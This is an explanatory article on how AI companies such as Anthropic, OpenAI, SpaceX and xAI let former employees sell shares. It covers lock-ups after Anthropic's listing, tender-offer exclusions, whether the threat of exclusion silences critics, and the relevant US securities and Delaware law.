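Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its prospectus sets separate schedules for when different groups of holders can sell their stock. Former employees are on the same schedule as current employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers. Eligible members of this group could sell up to 10% of their covered stock from the first day of trading. They may sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026, which one market strategist quoted by Financial Express expects in January.

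For a holder with 50,000 covered shares, the first step frees 5,000, worth $415,000 at the offer price, and the second frees 17,500 more. The other 27,500 stay locked for longer, but the last stage comes no later than a year after the date of the prospectus. IBTimes UK cautions that the provisions do not apply in the same way to every holder or security, so some former employees may have different terms in their own agreements.

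Under the published schedule, people who have left get the same early access as those who stayed, well ahead of Anthropic's seven co-founders. The founders' lock-up first eases after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day after the prospectus, whichever comes first, and they may then sell up to 29%.

Holders with less than 0.5% of Anthropic can start selling on 15 December, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Nearly all former employees must own less than that, but it is unclear from accounts of the prospectus whether they count as small outside investors or have to wait for the annual results, as current employees do.

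Anthropic also let existing shareholders sell in the offering itself but, as in a tender offer, only some could take part. Mint reported that they sold 23.65 million shares, worth about $1.96 billion at $83 each, but did not identify the sellers. When The Information reported on the plan earlier in the year, it could not establish whether the sellers would be early investors, executives or a broader group of employees. Existing shareholders sold no shares in SpaceX's offering.

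### Preset trading plans

After the 10% and 35% steps, most of Anthropic's current employees can sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, named after a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule. The employee commits in writing, well in advance, to the number of shares, the price and the date, which makes it hard to trade on confidential news learned later.

Companies usually require preset stock sale plans only of senior executives and some finance and legal staff. In July 2026, Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* relayed a report by The Information that the company might extend the requirement to everyone. Before the listing, Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser at Aspiriant who advises Anthropic employees, said the plans would let executives discuss the company's finances more openly with staff, because staff could not act on what they heard.

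According to Greenip, employees will have to set up their plans during a five-day window around quarterly results. Many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the regulator's minimum of 30. An employee who sets up a plan at the end of January could first sell shares under it around the end of March, if they are out of the lock-up by then.

The requirement doesn't extend to former staff in any of these accounts, and the reason for it applies to them only weakly. They no longer attend internal meetings or see unpublished results, and insider-trading law already forbids recent leavers to trade on any inside information they still have. If Anthropic requires the plans only of employees, people who have left will be freer than their former colleagues to choose when to sell, which reverses the usual position at a private company. If it also binds former staff through their equity agreements,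 they will be subject to the company's rules for longer, but those rules govern the timing of a sale and don't let Anthropic refuse one.

### The four companies compared

| Company | Former staff in company-run sales | Known grounds for exclusion | How holders can sell in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Included, but behind current staff in a cutback under the 2024 policy | Refusing a release or breaking a policy, in the old exit papers | Only in sales the company arranges or approves |
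| SpaceX | Could take part unless barred | Dishonesty or a policy breach, among others | On Nasdaq, with the lock-up about to end |
| xAI | Accounts of the 2025 offer differ; stock or cash in the merger | None published | On Nasdaq, for those who took SpaceX stock |
| Anthropic | Included in 2025 and 2026 | Less than the minimum service | On Nasdaq, in stages |

Only OpenAI still controls its former employees' access to a buyer. But the public knows little about how any of the four companies has used that control against individuals. SpaceX has not disclosed how many people it barred from tender offers or why, how often it bought back former employees' shares, or whether it ever paid $0 for them. TechCrunch named none of the people barred. For xAI, even the basic eligibility rule is uncertain. Anthropic has not published the criteria it used to select sellers or its standard separation agreement.

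Most of the public information comes from leaks or from disclosures companies made because they wanted to list their shares. SpaceX's repurchase terms were in force for years before it filed them with the regulator. By the time investors could read them, the listing was about to end SpaceX's right to use them.

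## Why do companies leave people out, and do the reasons hold?

Companies often exclude all former employees from tender offers, regardless of what any of them said or did. Gunderson Dettmer's *Private Market Liquidity* (2025) draws on 239 offers the law firm worked on. In the 18 months to June 2025, 87% of the offers were open to current staff and 54% to former staff. A company that includes former staff may limit the offer to those it laid off.

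Data from Carta, which makes software that startups use to track their shareholders, suggest even less access. In the median offer Carta administered over three and a half years, no former employees could sell, according to its *Tender-offer activity reaches a four-year high* (2026), although that figure may cover only buybacks. Carta's *A founder's guide to the tender offer* nevertheless describes former employees as typical sellers. Walker (2026), in *Startup Tender Offers Hit Record 16K Employees in 2025*, counted 16,538 people who sold stock in such offers in 2025, about 20% of them former employees. A former employee who isn't invited therefore can't conclude that the company is punishing her.

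Barring a person for something she did appears to be much rarer than keeping general discretion over who can sell. That is why Doug Brayley could tell CNBC that OpenAI's discretion was ordinary, while Mary Russell told TechCrunch that SpaceX's misconduct ban, which uses such discretion against individuals, sounded unusual.

Craig Jacoby, a partner at the law firm Cooley, advises companies to tightly restrict employees' share sales. In Founders Circle's *What Startups Need to Know About Employee Tender Offers*, he describes occasional company-run sales as what employees get in return, and says companies prefer to give their shareholders an equal opportunity to take part. Someone the company excludes faces the same restrictions but gets nothing in return, so the company should have a good reason for excluding them.

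### Secrets in the offer documents

OpenAI kept people at competitors out of its main offers to protect its secrets. In an internal document that CNBC saw, the company said the law required it to share certain information with all buyers and sellers in the same offer. In earlier offers, that information had included detailed financial data and non-public information about its deals with Microsoft, even while the two companies were still negotiating.

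This concern is serious because a rival that knew OpenAI's finances could use them to time its own fundraising or set its prices. An engineer who had moved to that rival could not forget what she had read, even if she meant to keep it secret.

The simplest alternative is to make every seller promise confidentiality before she can open the documents. Companies can hire an agent to share the documents on a secure platform, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Secondary Sales and Tender Offers* (2024). A seller could still break her promise and use what she learned, and the company might never find out. But OpenAI takes the same risk with current staff, who can read the documents, sell their shares and join a rival a week later.

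OpenAI could also put less in the documents. Gunderson Dettmer notes that no rule lists exactly what they must contain, and Jacoby says financial projections rarely belong there. A large pending deal is harder to leave out, because his test is whether the information would reasonably be expected to affect someone's decision to sell or hold. Shorter documents would therefore protect routine secrets but not the Microsoft negotiations, unless OpenAI delayed the tender offer until it had announced the deal. Founders Circle's *Provide Information to Employees* warns that an angry former employee could threaten legal action that might nullify the entire sale.

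A former employee who now works for a rival might agree to sell her shares without seeing the company's confidential information. She would sign a waiver acknowledging that the buyers know things she doesn't and that the price may be too low. She would have some protection, because people who had read everything would be selling at the same price. The company would be less protected, because US securities law voids agreements to waive compliance with its rules, including those on fraud.

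OpenAI's solution was to have people at competitors sell in separate deals. A seller who got the same price on nearly the same date would be about as well off as her former colleagues. The buyer generally can't purchase shares outside a tender offer while it is open, as McKinnon explains, so the separate sale would have to close just before or after it.

Companies already arrange separate sales for their own leaders. In 27% of the recent offers in Gunderson Dettmer's data, insiders sold before or after the main offer. These sales typically involve fewer than five people, but a separate sale by dozens of former employees might itself count as a tender offer, with the same duty to disclose.

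Goodwin's *Employee Private Tender Offers* (2018) points out that basic anti-fraud rules apply to all securities transactions, so even in a small private sale the company can't keep everything secret. If OpenAI bought its own shares from a rival's employee while hiding a deal that would raise their value, the employee might have a claim against OpenAI. Using an outside buyer who hadn't seen the secret information either would avoid much of this problem.

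In June 2024 OpenAI decided to let people who work at competitors take part in its tender offers after all. It has not explained how it protects the information now, but it evidently judged the risk manageable. Secrecy can justify treating these sellers differently, perhaps including a separate sale while a large deal is pending, but not leaving them with no way to sell.

### Rewarding the people who stay

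Companies also hold these sales to keep their staff, and paying people who have already left does little to help. Newsday described OpenAI's October 2025 sale as designed to retain employees. Walker writes that executives used to worry that staff would take the money and leave, but that tender offers now look like a major way to keep them. Excluding former staff probably does keep some people from leaving. An engineer with $2 million in shares will hesitate to resign if she can sell them only while she works there.

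But vested stock is pay for work an employee has already done, and her unvested stock rewards her for staying. The company can also set a minimum length of service, as Anthropic did. This rewards people who stayed for a while, whether or not they later left. In 39% of the recent offers in Gunderson Dettmer's data, some or all staff had to meet such a requirement, typically one to three years.

Many companies don't seem to fear that generous terms for former staff will lead many current staff to quit. Among companies that capped sales at a percentage of vested holdings, the median cap was 28% for former staff and 20% for current staff. OpenAI also let former staff take part in its October 2025 sale.

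Exclusion can also backfire. An employee who expects to lose access to tender offers when she resigns has good reason to sell as much as she can and then leave. Larry Albukerk, whose firm EB Exchange helps tech workers sell private stock, told CNBC that treating former employees as opponents can damage morale, since current employees will eventually leave too. Employees who expect the company to exclude them later may value their stock less and so have less reason to stay.

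### When the buyers' money runs short

OpenAI gave two practical reasons for letting current staff sell before former staff. It wanted to avoid delaying current staff's sale, and it wanted to see how much they would sell before it committed to terms for everyone else. The second reason makes sense because, as Gunderson Dettmer notes, it can be difficult to find out beforehand how much people want to sell without breaking the tender-offer rules.

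Buyers' money does often run short. In the median offer on Carta's platform in early 2021, holders were willing to sell 73.8% of the shares buyers wanted, according to Carta's *Tender offers are helping fill the gap*. The figure was 99.9% in the first half of 2025 and still 93.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Once holders have offered all the shares buyers want, letting former employees sell more reduces how much current employees can sell.

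In recent share sales at the largest AI companies, including OpenAI's in October 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026, buyers had more money than they needed to buy all the shares offered. Excluding former staff from those sales would have left even more money unspent without helping any current employee.

When staff offer more stock than the buyer will take, giving current staff priority, as OpenAI has promised to do since 2024, addresses the problem better than excluding former staff. A company that needs to see current staff's demand first can run a second offer soon afterwards, whereas OpenAI's former staff typically waited months. If the company buys the stock itself, it can use the shorter minimum period described in Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Order Permits Shorter Tender Offer Timelines* (2026) and hold two offers in the four weeks that one used to take.

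A shortage of money is an especially poor reason to exclude one person, because an engineer selling $400,000 of stock in a $600 million offer would use less than 0.07% of the money.

### Theft and other misconduct

A company's reluctance to arrange a payout for someone who is stealing from it is understandable. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had sold the company about $7 million of stock that July. xAI alleges that he copied its files on the day he completed his second sale (Keegan, 2025, *Musk’s xAI sues former employee, alleging theft of trade secrets*). He quit three days later to join OpenAI. According to the complaint, he then admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*).

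If the allegations are true and xAI had known in time, it would have had good reason to withhold the money. But Li still worked at xAI when he sold, so a rule excluding former employees would not have stopped him. His case supports a measure against theft by anyone, including current staff.

Letting the company alone decide who is guilty is risky. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 because xAI had identified eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time but no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

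She dismissed an amended version in June and did not let xAI try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she found that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. The rulings concerned OpenAI's conduct and didn't clear Li or anyone else. But an employer that infers so much from a group of departures could easily exclude innocent people from a share sale.

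A company with real evidence of theft can sue and ask the court to freeze the money from the sale, or have a third party hold the disputed amount until a court or arbitrator decides. Either measure protects the company from paying a thief and then having to recover the money. A permanent ban based on the company's own opinion goes much further, especially if it covers shares worth far more than the alleged damage.

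### Paperwork, tax and the next appraisal

Including former employees takes extra work. The company has to reach them and pay them, and it may have to withhold tax from someone who left its payroll years ago, according to Baker McKenzie's *Tax and Legal Considerations for Global Tender Offers* (2025). In some countries, an exemption from securities rules may cover only current employees, so an offer to former staff could require further filings.

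These burdens matter most to small companies. The median offer by an early-stage startup on Carta was only $8.5 million in the first half of 2026. In a sale of several billion dollars, the burdens are trivial. Gunderson Dettmer reports that the agent handling the payments charges from about $15,000 to hundreds of thousands of dollars in the largest deals. Companies can pass such fees on to sellers, who typically pay less than 1% of their proceeds. At 1%, the engineer would pay $4,000 to sell $400,000 of stock, which she would surely prefer to no sale.

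Companies may also worry about their next 409A valuation, the appraisal that US private companies use to set the exercise price of new options. Suppose a company's appraisal is $20 a share and it pays employees $40 in a tender offer. The extra $20 may be taxed as pay or as part of the share price. Sellers usually prefer the second because it can mean a lower tax rate, but it may raise the next appraisal, which makes new options less attractive to recruits.

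The extra money looks less like pay when many of the sellers are former employees, so a company that wants to keep its appraisal low has some reason to leave them out. This reason is weaker at a company that pays new staff in RSUs, which have no exercise price. Admitting one more former employee would also hardly affect the appraisal.

### Someone who has only criticised the company

Suppose the engineer left after five years, took a job at a university and told a newspaper that the company had cut its safety tests short. She doesn't work for a competitor and hasn't taken any files. Most of the company's reasons don't justify treating her worse than other former employees.

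| Reason | Could it single her out? | Does it apply to current staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Only if she seems likely to leak the offer documents | Yes, they can also leak them or join a rival |
| Retention | No, it covers everyone who has left | No |
| Limited money | No | Yes, every seller uses some of it |
| Misconduct | Only if the company counts criticism as misconduct | Yes |
| Paperwork and tax | No | Partly, though they are easier to reach and pay |

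The company might argue that someone who talks to journalists could give them the offer documents. That could happen, but current staff can leak documents too. CNBC's 2024 reporting on OpenAI drew on internal documents and Slack messages, and OpenAI kept its offers open to current staff afterwards. A promise to keep the offer documents confidential would address this risk and still leave the engineer free to talk about safety tests.

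Misconduct is an easier reason to apply too widely. Under a clause as broad as SpaceX's, a company can treat her interview as a policy breach and exclude her on the same ground as someone who stole from it.

A company that wanted to exclude critics would have trouble saying so openly. Offer documents typically state who may take part, and Gunderson Dettmer warns that companies may have to defend their criteria to anyone eligible to sell. Current employees would see a rule against critics and might reasonably wonder whether it would be applied to them. A vaguer condition, such as OpenAI's old requirement to comply with company policies, lets a company exclude the same people without saying why.

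## What does exclusion cost, and does the threat keep people quiet?

A critic excluded from a tender offer can end up richer than the colleagues who sold in it. Anthropic's April 2026 offer paid $25.91 a share, and the company listed at $83 a share seven months later (Anthropic, 2026). Someone who had to keep 10,000 shares held stock worth $830,000 at the listing price, 3.2 times the $259,100 that a colleague received for selling the same number in April.

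But her exclusion did not produce that profit, since a colleague who was invited to sell could also have kept all her shares. The choice between cash and stock has value on the day of the offer, whatever the price does later. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, sold shares at $25.91, according to Protos.

If the price had halved instead, the seller would still have had her $259,100, while the excluded holder's stock would have been worth $129,550. The financial firm Truist studied 32 of the biggest stock-market listings ever and found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic's own shares reached $115.10 on their first day, fell to $73.85 within a week and closed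 at $106.45 on 30 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026).

Exclusion hurts most when the holder has a bill to pay. The engineer with 50,000 shares had $850,000 of extra taxable income when she exercised her options. Suppose she borrowed $340,000 at 10% annual interest to pay the tax. If she can sell 10,000 shares at $40 and pays $60,000 in tax on the gain, she has just enough left to repay the $340,000.

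If the company excludes her, she owes $374,000 a year later. Suppose the company then invites her to a second offer, but the price has halved to $20. Under the 20% limit she can still sell only 10,000 shares, now for $200,000, so she still owes $174,000. If the price had tripled instead, she could have repaid everything at the second offer and had a lot of money left, as long as her lender was willing to wait.

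### Putting a price on speaking

A rough estimate of what it costs to speak multiplies the value of the stock, the discount for being unable to sell it, and the chance of exclusion. For a former employee with $5 million of stock, a 30% discount and a 10% chance of exclusion, the expected cost is:

$5,000,000 × 30% × 10% = $150,000

The 30% is an assumption, which can be loosely compared with figures from Anthropic's prospectus. Protos calculates that Anthropic's board valued the stock at about $71.43 a share on 30 September, after what the prospectus calls a "discount for lack of marketability". That was 14% below the listing price seven weeks later, although some of the gap may reflect changes in the market. The discount should be larger at a company with no plans to list.

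If the holder wants an extra 10% a year for having her money locked up, a 30% discount corresponds to a wait of a little under four years.

| Expected wait | Discount | Expected cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | $23,000 |
| 1 year | 9% | $45,000 |
| 4 years | 32% | $158,000 |
| 8 years | 53% | $267,000 |

If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 as planned, with a six-month lock-up, a former employee might expect to wait about a year to sell shares. That prospect makes the threat of exclusion much weaker than in 2024, when no listing was in sight. The threat will grow stronger again if OpenAI postpones the listing once more.

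The 10% chance is also a guess. At 1% the original sum falls to $15,000, and at 50% it rises to $750,000. Former employees have little to base their own estimates on, because companies don't publish lists of the people they exclude. A company could raise everyone's estimate by excluding one well-known critic, or just by mentioning the possibility of exclusion in its exit papers.

These figures are averages, and most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of a very large one. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. The next table applies this model to two people who each hold $5 million of stock but have different savings. It compares a 10% chance of exclusion, which would cost each of them $1.5 million at a 30% discount, with a 10% chance that the company cancels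 the stock.

| Holder | Would pay to avoid the risk of exclusion | Would pay to avoid the risk of cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| $20 million in other savings | $154,000 | $552,000 |
| $1 million in other savings | $170,000 | $984,000 |

On these assumptions, OpenAI weakened its threat a great deal when it switched from cancellation to exclusion. But the table probably understates the cost of exclusion for the person with $1 million in savings, because it uses the same 30% discount for everyone. Someone with most of her wealth in one stock has more reason to sell, so being unable to sell costs her more. At a 60% discount, she would pay about $400,000 to avoid the risk.

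Even $150,000 could be enough to keep someone quiet. She would bear the whole cost, while most of the benefit of a warning would go to other people. She may also hope that a former colleague with less to lose will speak first.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI for two years, refused to sign the company's exit papers and faced the harsher threat of having his equity cancelled. TIME puts the equity at about $2 million.

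In a thread started by simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity he gave up was hard to value but probably came to at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to a reader that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he had given up. Using TIME's figure for the equity, that would leave them with about $350,000.

He had wanted to stay able to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was a bit scared of media attention and did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him, so refusing the exit papers did not leave him free to say everything he knew.

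Given OpenAI's later assurances, Kokotajlo presumably kept the equity he had expected to lose, but he had to decide before OpenAI gave them. Few people would give up most of their family's wealth for the right to make criticisms they had not yet worked out.

People who had nothing bad to say about OpenAI lost little by promising not to criticise it, so those who signed should not all be counted as silenced critics. Outsiders could not tell the two groups apart, because the agreement itself was secret. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had met many people who were unsure what their agreements covered and so shared almost nothing about the organisation.

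### What other former staff feared

Altman's apology did not reassure the former OpenAI employees who spoke to Vox, because the company's documents gave it many ways to retaliate and giving up one left the others in place. The man OpenAI threatened to exclude after he hired a lawyer called these powers a "legal retaliation toolbox".

A former SpaceX employee told TechCrunch that the company's stock terms "keep everyone under their control, even if they have left the company". The employee was referring both to the risk of having to return valuable shares for nothing and to the ban from tender offers.

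These accounts are credible, and the people who gave them had good reason to stay anonymous. But they come from a handful of people willing to talk to reporters, so they don't show how common the fear was. They also mostly concern the companies' power over equity in general, which makes it hard to know how frightened anyone would have been if exclusion from a tender offer had been the only threat.

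### A resignation before the stock vested

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had given up his equity to leave. None of it had vested, because Anthropic required six months' service and Coxon had worked there for four, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Anyone who resigned after four months would also have lost their equity, whether or not they criticised the company.

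Coxon said he had nothing to gain from boosting Anthropic's valuation because he had left before his stock vested. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, he did not want to make the company more valuable if he no longer believed in what it was building. Both remarks suggest that owning stock can make people reluctant to speak even if nobody threatens them, because they profit when the company does well.

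He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and needed its consent to sell. He nonetheless wrote, in a post with more than 115 million views, that people who build AI believe it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. But his warning was mainly about the industry, and he said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. An employee who accuses a company of a specific breach gives it a stronger motive to retaliate.

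### Stock options and whistleblowing at public companies

In the best-known study of whether stock keeps employees quiet, *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined whether companies that misstated their finances gave ordinary employees more stock options, and whether those options made whistleblowing less likely. They analysed 784 shareholder class actions (Posner, 2016) against 663 firms over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011 (Fortune, 2017).

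In theory, an employee who exposes fraudulent reporting lowers the value of her own options, because such reporting usually inflates the share price and options are worth more when the price is high.

CFO reports that misreporting firms granted ordinary employees options worth an average of 2.49% of outstanding shares between the start of the violation and its discovery, compared with 1.62% at similar firms. Fortune reports a much smaller difference of 14%, probably because that figure adjusts for other differences between the firms. Grants fell by 32% after the misreporting ended.

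The second comparison is more relevant to whether people stay quiet. Among the misreporting firms, those without a whistleblower had granted options on 2.44% of their shares during the violation, 78% more than the 1.37% at firms with one.

This pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that options kept anyone quiet. Sloan's *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. Fast-growing firms, for example, may grant more options and also be more tempted to exaggerate their results. Employees who receive generous grants may also like their employer more and suspect it less. And the sample includes only firms that were sued, so it misses any fraud that employees successfully kept secret.

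It is also plausible that stock encourages people to speak, because an owner who plans to keep her shares for years wants the company to stop a fraud before it grows. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* makes this argument for executives but also notes contrary research, citing a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman that found unrestricted stock reduces whistleblowing. That would make sense if people who can sell soon care more about the current price than about the company's long-term health.

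This research applies only partly to private AI companies. The firms Call and colleagues studied were publicly traded, so their employees could generally sell stock without the company's permission. If options kept those employees quiet, it was because speaking out could lower the share price, not because they risked being excluded from a sale.

The same motive exists at a private company. Suppose the engineer reveals that a model failed its safety tests, and the company's value falls by 10%. She loses $200,000 on her $2 million of stock even if the company invites her to every future offer. If exclusion would reduce the value of her stock by 30%, a 10% chance of it costs her an expected $60,000. Guaranteed access to tender offers would therefore still leave her with a strong reason to keep quiet.

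However, a warning about safety may not lower a company's share price, whereas investors have an obvious reason to pay less when a company admits that it overstated its profits. Two months after Coxon's warnings reached a very large audience, demand for Anthropic's shares was so strong that the company priced them above its original range of $70 to $78.

Former employees also differ from most people in the study because they no longer have a job to lose. Rajgopal stressed the fear of dismissal when he discussed the findings, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016). A former employee's equity may be the main thing the company can still use against her, so a threat to it could matter more to her than to a current employee.

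### Those who spoke anyway

Several former OpenAI employees have criticised the company under their own names. Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton and Kokotajlo joined the court brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, and less than two weeks later they signed an open letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring, Fortune reported. They were clearly willing to accept some risk, but OpenAI had already relaxed its terms, so their example may only show how people act after a company weakens its threat.

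The best counter-evidence would be someone who criticised a company, remained a shareholder and then sold in its next tender offer. It is not publicly known whether any of the three did so. OpenAI is not known to have carried out its threat, which should reassure its former employees today. But this is weak evidence about the threat's effect in 2024, because OpenAI would not have had to carry it out if it had frightened everyone into signing.

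Money from earlier share sales gives people more freedom to leave, and probably to speak. Raines, in *OpenAI is in the business of making OpenAI employees rich*, connects the resignations of at least nine senior people at OpenAI within a year to the tender offer of early 2024. Many had joined when the company was worth $20 billion or less and could sell at a valuation of $86 billion. He asks why someone who was already rich and could easily find work elsewhere would stay at a company whose mission had changed. This is a persuasive explanation of the resignations, but most people who resign don't go on to criticise their employer.

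Many more people at AI companies now have this kind of financial security, especially since Anthropic's listing. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former Anthropic employees could hold at least $1 million of vested equity before tax, according to VCCircle.

But people who wait for this security may speak late. NDTV notes that most of the researchers who left large AI companies over safety worries, especially at Google, had stayed for years and cashed out their stock first. Someone who discovers a danger in her second year and waits through two annual tender offers to mention it will be describing systems the company has already replaced. The people with the most recent knowledge have often sold the least stock, so they have the most to lose from exclusion.

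## Does the law let a company choose its sellers and shut out those who join a rival?

Suppose a researcher in California leaves a private AI company incorporated in Delaware and joins a rival, keeping her 50,000 vested shares. The company then arranges a tender offer at $40 a share and invites all its former employees except those who work for competitors. Federal securities law gives her almost no help. She has a good argument under California employment law, but Delaware law favours the company, and no court appears to have decided a case like hers.

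### When a purchase counts as a tender offer

No statute or rule defines a tender offer, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted in its *Commission Guidance on Mini-Tender Offers and Limited Partnership Tender Offers* (2000). Courts usually apply eight factors from *Wellman v. Dickinson*, a 1979 federal case in New York. They consider whether the buyer approaches many holders, seeks a large part of the stock, pays a premium, refuses to negotiate, makes the purchase depend on holders offering a fixed number of shares, sets a deadline, puts holders under pressure, and announces the plan while buying quickly. An offer need not meet all eight. McKinnon adds that some courts simply ask whether the sellers need the protection of securities law.

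Private companies rarely advertise their share sales, so the number of people approached matters most in deciding whether a sale is a tender offer, according to Gunderson Dettmer. OpenAI's 2024 sale to SoftBank easily qualifies because about 400 people had the same price and deadline. A sale that one investor negotiates with one former researcher probably isn't a tender offer. If a company directs former employees at rivals to individual deals, as OpenAI once did, they may therefore lose the deadline and payment rules that protect their former colleagues. The general ban on securities fraud still covers them.

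### What federal law requires of a private company

The SEC's Regulation 14E applies to every tender offer, including offers for a private company's stock. It requires buyers to keep an offer open for at least 20 business days and to pay promptly once it ends. Section 14(e) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans fraud in connection with any tender offer.

An April 2026 order (SEC, 2026) shortened the minimum period for some tender offers but did not widen the right to take part, because none of its conditions requires a company to invite every holder. A private company can now close an offer after ten business days if the company or its wholly owned subsidiary is the buyer and pays a fixed cash price. The company must also tell holders about any price change by 9 a.m. on the fifth business day before the offer closes. An offer funded by outside investors, like Anthropic's in 2026, still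 needs the full 20 business days.

The fraud ban in section 14(e) would help the researcher if the company lied, for example by announcing that all former employees could sell. It does little against an openly stated exclusion. In *Schreiber v. Burlington Northern* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that conduct is "manipulative" under section 14(e) only if it involves misrepresentation or nondisclosure, however unfair it is.

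A shareholder excluded from a buyback would need the all-holders rule, Rule 13e-4(f)(8). It requires a company making a tender offer for its own stock to open the offer to every holder of that class of shares and pay each seller the highest price it pays anyone. The rule makes an exception where a state forbids the offer, but not for shareholders who work at competitors. However, it covers only companies that have registered a class of shares with the SEC or must file regular reports, plus certain investment funds. The SEC's *Tender offers by issuers* still defined the rule's coverage this way in June 2026.

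Rule 14d-10 sets the same requirements for outside buyers, but only if the stock is registered and the buyer would own more than 5% of the class afterwards.

| Protection | Private company | Listed company, buying its own shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fraud | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum period | 20 business days, or 10 for some cash buybacks | 20 business days, or 10 for some cash buybacks |
| Prompt payment | Yes | Yes |
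| Open to every holder | No | Yes |
| Highest price for every seller | No | Yes |
| Proportional cutback | No | Yes, with small exceptions |
| Right to withdraw shares while the offer is open | No | Yes |

The all-holders rule grew out of a 1985 takeover fight in which the oil company Unocal tried to fend off a hostile bidder, Mesa Petroleum, by offering to buy stock from every shareholder except Mesa. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the exclusion. The SEC then required companies to include all holders in such offers, effective 17 July 1986, which ended the tactic at public companies. Delaware's more permissive approach still governs private companies.

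A company must generally register a class of stock once 2,000 people hold it, or 500 people who don't meet the SEC's tests for wealth or expertise. But people who received their shares through an exempt employee pay plan don't count towards either number, so a company can pay thousands of people in stock without having to register it.

OpenAI will come under the rule when it lists, but by then its former employees will need it much less. Even at listed companies, the 5% threshold exempts some large purchases. The $6.6 billion of stock sold in OpenAI's October 2025 sale was about 1.3% of the company. An outside investor who bought that percentage of a listed company and owned no other shares in it would not have to invite every shareholder to sell.

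### What "sole discretion" permits

If no federal rule requires the company to invite the researcher, she has to look at her contract. The contract may well give the company sole discretion over who sells, as OpenAI's documents did.

Every Delaware contract includes an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. A party with discretion under the contract must use it in good faith, and calling that discretion "sole" does not by itself remove the duty. But Delaware judges read the duty narrowly. They ask what the parties would have agreed to if they had thought about the problem when they signed, and they won't use the covenant to override a term already in the contract.

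*Nemec v. Shrader* (2010) shows how little the implied covenant of good faith may protect a former employee. The consulting firm Booz Allen had the right to buy back retired officers' stock at book value once they had been retired for two years. It bought out two retirees shortly before selling its government business to the investment firm Carlyle, a deal that would have paid them several times as much. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled 3–2 for the company because the contract plainly allowed the purchase and the retirees could have bargained for better terms. The dissenting judges thought the retirees had made a plausible case that the company acted in bad faith to enrich its remaining stockholders.

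A judge who follows *Nemec* would probably let a company exclude people at competitors if the contract allows it to choose the sellers. Protecting confidential information is an ordinary business reason for doing so, even if the company could protect it in other ways. The researcher would have a better case if the company claimed she had broken a policy when it knew she hadn't, or kept her out of the offer so it could buy her shares cheaply later.

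As a stockholder, she can also argue that the directors owe her fiduciary duties. OpenAI's former staff gained a clearer claim of this kind when the company converted their profit units into common stock. But Delaware directors need not treat all stockholders alike. In *Nixon v. Blackwell* (1993), a closely held company gave its employee stockholders ways to cash out that other stockholders didn't have. The directors benefited personally, so the court examined whether the arrangement was fair. It found the arrangement fair because wanting employees to own the company was a legitimate reason for the difference.

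*Nixon* supports favouring current staff over all former employees. It gives less support to a company that invites most former employees and excludes only those at rivals, because neither group still works there.

### Delaware's rule on forfeiture

Delaware courts have also ruled directly on contracts that penalize people for joining a competitor. A non-compete agreement forbids someone to work for a rival, while a forfeiture-for-competition clause lets them take the job but makes them give up money or stock. Delaware judges review whether a non-compete's length and scope are reasonable, but in 2024 the state's Supreme Court decided that forfeiture clauses don't get this review.

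*Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* concerned six former partners of a financial firm. Their partnership agreement let the firm withhold payments it owed them if they competed within four years of leaving. A lower court found the terms too broad and ordered the firm to pay the partners $12.5 million, according to Proskauer's *Delaware Supreme Court Validates Forfeiture-for-Competition Provision in Unanimous Reversal of Chancery Court*. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that such clauses "do not prohibit employees from competing and remaining in their chosen profession" (quoted by Proskauer).

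The partners in *Cantor* were sophisticated and had signed a partnership agreement. In December 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* extended the ruling to ordinary employee stock. Rutledge had received RSUs from LKQ, a car-parts company, and agreed to give up the benefits and repay his proceeds if he competed within nine months of leaving. He resigned and soon joined a competitor.

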